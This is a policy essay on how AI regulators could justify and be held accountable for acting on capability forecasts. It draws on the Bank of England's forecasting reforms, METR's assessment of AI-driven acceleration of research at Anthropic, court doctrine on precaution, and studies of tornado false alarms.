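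Ben Bernanke recommended dropping the Bank of England's fan charts, and the Bank agreed that they had not been an effective way to explain risks to the public. It accepted all 12 of his recommendations.

The review covered forecasting, so it did not assess whether the committee had set the right interest rates. It also deferred the question of whether the committee should publish its own expected path for rates. In November 2023, the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee had partly blamed the Bank's errors on a lack of intellectual diversity. Bernanke's finding that other forecasters made similar errors weakens that explanation for the Bank in particular, but it doesn't rule out that economists everywhere were thinking too much alike.

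Scenarios can also make a forecaster harder to hold to account. A bank that publishes five of them will probably find that one was fairly close. Readers can check the bank's accuracy only if it says how likely each scenario is or also publishes a main forecast.

The Bank of England has gradually changed what it publishes. In November 2024 it set out three cases for how long high inflation might last and based its main forecast on the middle one. In May 2025 it published two scenarios, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. Since November 2025, each committee member has explained their own vote in the minutes, which makes it easier to see what each member expected.

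### What AI regulation has so far

| Monetary policy in Britain | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| The government sets a numerical target | Laws describe catastrophic harms but set no acceptable level of risk |
| The Bank publishes a forecast every quarter | Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice estimate when they will reach the next risk tier |
| Members vote by name and publish minutes | None |
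| The governor explains large misses | Developers report serious incidents, but nobody has to explain a wrong forecast |
| Parliament holds regular hearings | Legislators hold occasional hearings |
| The Bank's board commissions outside reviews | Some developers invite reviewers, and Illinois will require audits from 2028 |

Legislators could copy most of the left-hand column fairly easily, but the data behind it would be harder to reproduce. The Bank cannot edit or delay the monthly inflation figure, so anyone who thinks the Bank is wrong can check. AI companies usually decide who sees the evidence about their own progress.

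### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is probably the best example so far of an outside check on such evidence. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

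Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computation used in each area of training, and a forecast of a future model's results. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR did not ask to use the unreleased models. It also learned when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees, so it could use one timeline for public models and models that Anthropic never released.

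Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was that its models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these versions fit the data about equally well.

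Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Taken literally, this means if progress is twice as fast as before, it would still be 1.2 times as fast without AI. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

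In informal polls, employees said on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the figure is at least compatible with a doubling of overall progress. Progress depends on computation and better methods. If computation keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computation for experiments. If these matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find.

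The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If researchers' work counted for a third instead of a half, that work would have to speed up eight to 27 times, the cube of two to three. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Many outsiders had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

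### What the public could not see

METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving and details of possible bottlenecks. Without that evidence, it is especially hard for outsiders to judge what will happen next. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A regulator would want to know this before acting on a forecast, but outsiders cannot check it.

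Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a serious argument even for someone who doesn't care about Anthropic's profits, because publishing the details could speed up what METR was measuring. But it is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, not from a government. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

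METR also disclosed some weaknesses in the process. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between improving capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR added that criticizing a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies, a risk that Britain's statistical office doesn't face with the Bank of England.

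The terms of METR's reviews have improved, though. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the company's August report for METR. The reviewers saw only the report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions to their review. For the November assessment, METR saw far more and could at least tell readers about the redactions.

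### Anthropic's August risk report

METR also reviewed Anthropic's earlier public statements. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in this judgment because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further improvement.

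METR was allowed to read the private version of the report, which gave more detail. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

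The uncertainty was too large for anyone to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but the difference mattered because Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for automated research at a doubling. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, so the public wording probably hid no immediate danger, though it did hide how close the company thought it might be to the threshold. Cotra notes that in early November, Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended filing on November 10.

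METR had already made a similar complaint in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covered Anthropic's February report. METR agreed with the company's overall conclusion but not that the evidence supported it. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used AI models, and METR found that the survey provided little information about the level of risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

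California's SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. That rule could deter lies, but it would be hard to enforce against a company that described an estimate of 1.97 as less than two. Requiring developers to publish the estimate and its range would be simpler. Anthropic could have written "Between 1.1 and 2.9, most likely about 2" without using more space than its original sentence, and readers would have learned that the threshold might already have been crossed.

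### How American courts treat predictions

A company that receives an order from an AI regulator could sue, and the regulator would then have to defend its forecast before a judge. By contrast, courts leave interest rate decisions, which also rely on forecasts, almost entirely to central banks.

The most helpful American case for a regulator that acts on forecasts is *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste in permanent storage would release nothing harmful, although no permanent store existed. The Supreme Court upheld this, partly because the commission had considered the uncertainties openly and used pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in the same calculation. The Court also wrote that when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

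The 1980 Benzene case shows a limit to that deference. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. It reasoned that nobody had shown any level of a cancer-causing substance to be safe, so it should require the lowest level industry could manage. The Supreme Court struck down the rule. According to the leading opinion, the agency first had to show that the existing level more likely than not posed a significant risk.

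The opinion allowed the agency to act without certainty. It suggested that a one in a billion chance of death would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance significant. The agency could also use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

A regulator might not be able to use the standard that AI companies have applied to biological weapons. Anthropic, for example, added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a dangerous capability. A company can add safeguards for any reason, but an agency that required them for this reason could lose in court if a judge read its statute the way the Supreme Court read the one in the Benzene case. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring developers to prove that their models are safe, as it does with makers of new medicines.

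*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) makes the wording of the statute more important. For 40 years, American courts had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law, but they now decide for themselves what the law means. If a statute covers models that "pose" a serious risk, a judge will decide whether that includes a model that will probably pose one next year, and may disagree with the agency. Courts still defer to agencies on facts and policy. In *Seven County v. Eagle County* (2025), a dispute about a railway's environmental effects, the Supreme Court cited *Baltimore Gas* and again told judges to defer to agencies' predictions. Congress should therefore say explicitly that an agency may act on an expected capability, and how far ahead it may look.

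### Precaution in European courts

European law accepts precaution more openly, but it also requires evidence. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic farmers added to animal feed, because it might make bacteria resistant to medicines people need. The EU's own scientific committee had advised that this use posed no immediate risk, and Pfizer, which made the additive, sued.

In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that the authorities did not have to wait until the risk had become real, but they could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk based on conjecture that science had not verified. The data available at the time had to provide adequate evidence of the danger, even if they did not prove it. The authorities could disagree with their scientific committee only if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality.

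A general worry that AI might someday become uncontrollable would probably fail this test. A measured acceleration would be much more likely to pass if it came with a stated range and an explanation of how it could lead to a specific danger.

The same record would serve an American or a European regulator. In it, the regulator would state the capability it expected, the date by which it expected it, the probability, and the test results or trend behind the forecast. It would also respond to the best contrary evidence, such as METR's estimate of 1.4 when all developers are included, and explain why a milder measure would not be enough. The regulator would have to write all this down before acting, because American courts judge an agency on the reasons it gave at the time and generally ignore better ones its lawyers think of later.

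Secret evidence makes such a record harder to build. A judge can read confidential documents in private, but the company's critics and competitors cannot respond to data they haven't seen, and American courts have long been wary of rules based on data known only to the agency. A regulator with only the public version of METR's report would itself be relying on a conclusion without most of the evidence for it.

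### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

A regulator may win in court and still lose credibility if its forecasts keep proving wrong. The best evidence on whether false alarms damage credibility comes from US tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are not followed by a tornado.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different rates of false alarms. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. False alarms and the length of warning had effects of about the same size, so forecasters would not have saved lives overall by issuing more warnings to miss fewer tornadoes.

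JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) found no such effect. In four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states, a county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether people took shelter. Most people did not know the rate and thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

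Simmons and Sutter did not observe what people did when they heard a warning, and places with many false alarms may be more dangerous for reasons their data did not include. Lim and colleagues relied on what people said they did, which may differ from what they actually do. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms can reduce compliance but do not necessarily do so, even when most warnings are false.

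The comparison with AI is also loose. A family can ignore a tornado warning, and heeding it takes only half an hour in the basement, whereas a company must obey an AI rule that can cost it millions. Trust would matter more for what the law cannot easily compel, such as early preparation, candid reporting by employees and legislators' willingness to renew an agency's powers. AI companies also employ lobbyists to remind legislators of each false alarm.

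### When a false alarm is easy to see

Officials usually get more blame for acting too late than for requiring needless safeguards, because everyone can see the victims of a late response, while needless safeguards just add to the price of a product.

The American vaccination campaign against swine flu is an exception. In early 1976 the virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. Federal health officials feared a pandemic like the one in 1918, and President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. About 45 million people received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, but the vaccine was linked to roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The government stopped the campaign that December, and the head of the Center for Disease Control lost his job.

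This false alarm was visible because the forecast was about a particular winter and doctors could count the people harmed by the response. The government also commissioned an outside review by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg (1978), who criticized officials for deciding more than they had to at the start. The government could have made the vaccine in the spring and waited for signs that the virus was spreading before giving it to anyone. Officials had also not arranged to reconsider the plan as evidence came in. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic avoided deciding too much at the start by building its safeguards months before it decided whether to turn them on.

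### Duties a law could impose

A law could first require the regulator to publish any forecast it acts on, including the probability, the deadline and the assumptions. Any evidence that has to stay secret could go to an auditor and a committee of legislators immediately, and to the public after a fixed period. The Bank of England waits eight years to release its transcripts. Two years might be enough for AI, since competitors would probably have discovered the same methods by then. A company could ask for longer if it could show that they hadn't.

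Somebody other than the forecaster should score the forecast and publish the score. It should show where the error came from, as Bernanke recommended. Suppose a regulator forecasts that the best model will have a time horizon of 100 hours in a year, assuming that developers quadruple their training computation. The actual time horizon is 60 hours, and computation only doubled. When the regulator's staff rerun the forecast with the correct computation figure, they get 70 hours. The assumption about computation therefore caused 30 hours of the error and the rest of the forecasting method caused 10, so the staff should mainly look at how they predict investment in computation.

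If a rule has prevented the event the regulator forecast, the scorer could still check the regulator's forecasts of test results and release dates, and any forecasts the regulator chose not to act on.

An order based on a forecast should also expire. If a regulator imposes safeguards because it expects a capability within 12 months, the order could lapse after 18 unless the regulator publishes a new forecast and explains how the old one turned out. The regulator would then have to justify keeping the safeguards if the danger had not arrived. However, a company may do the minimum and wait for the order to lapse. Expiry dates suit filters and access limits better than secure buildings, which take years to justify the investment. They would also be a mistake for the agency's testing staff, whom it needs whether or not the last forecast was right.

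Finally, the regulator should have to explain itself when it does nothing. American law has a precedent in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The Environmental Protection Agency had declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because of scientific uncertainty. The Supreme Court held that general uncertainty was not a sufficient reason, and that the agency had to say so if it thought it knew too little to judge whether the gases contributed to global warming.

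An AI law could require an open letter from the regulator, like the one the Bank of England's governor must write when inflation is too far from its target. Whenever the published probability of a dangerous capability passed a set level and the regulator took no action, its head would have a month to write to the legislature explaining why waiting was safe and what evidence would change the decision. If the capability then arrived early, legislators could refer to the letter at the hearing.
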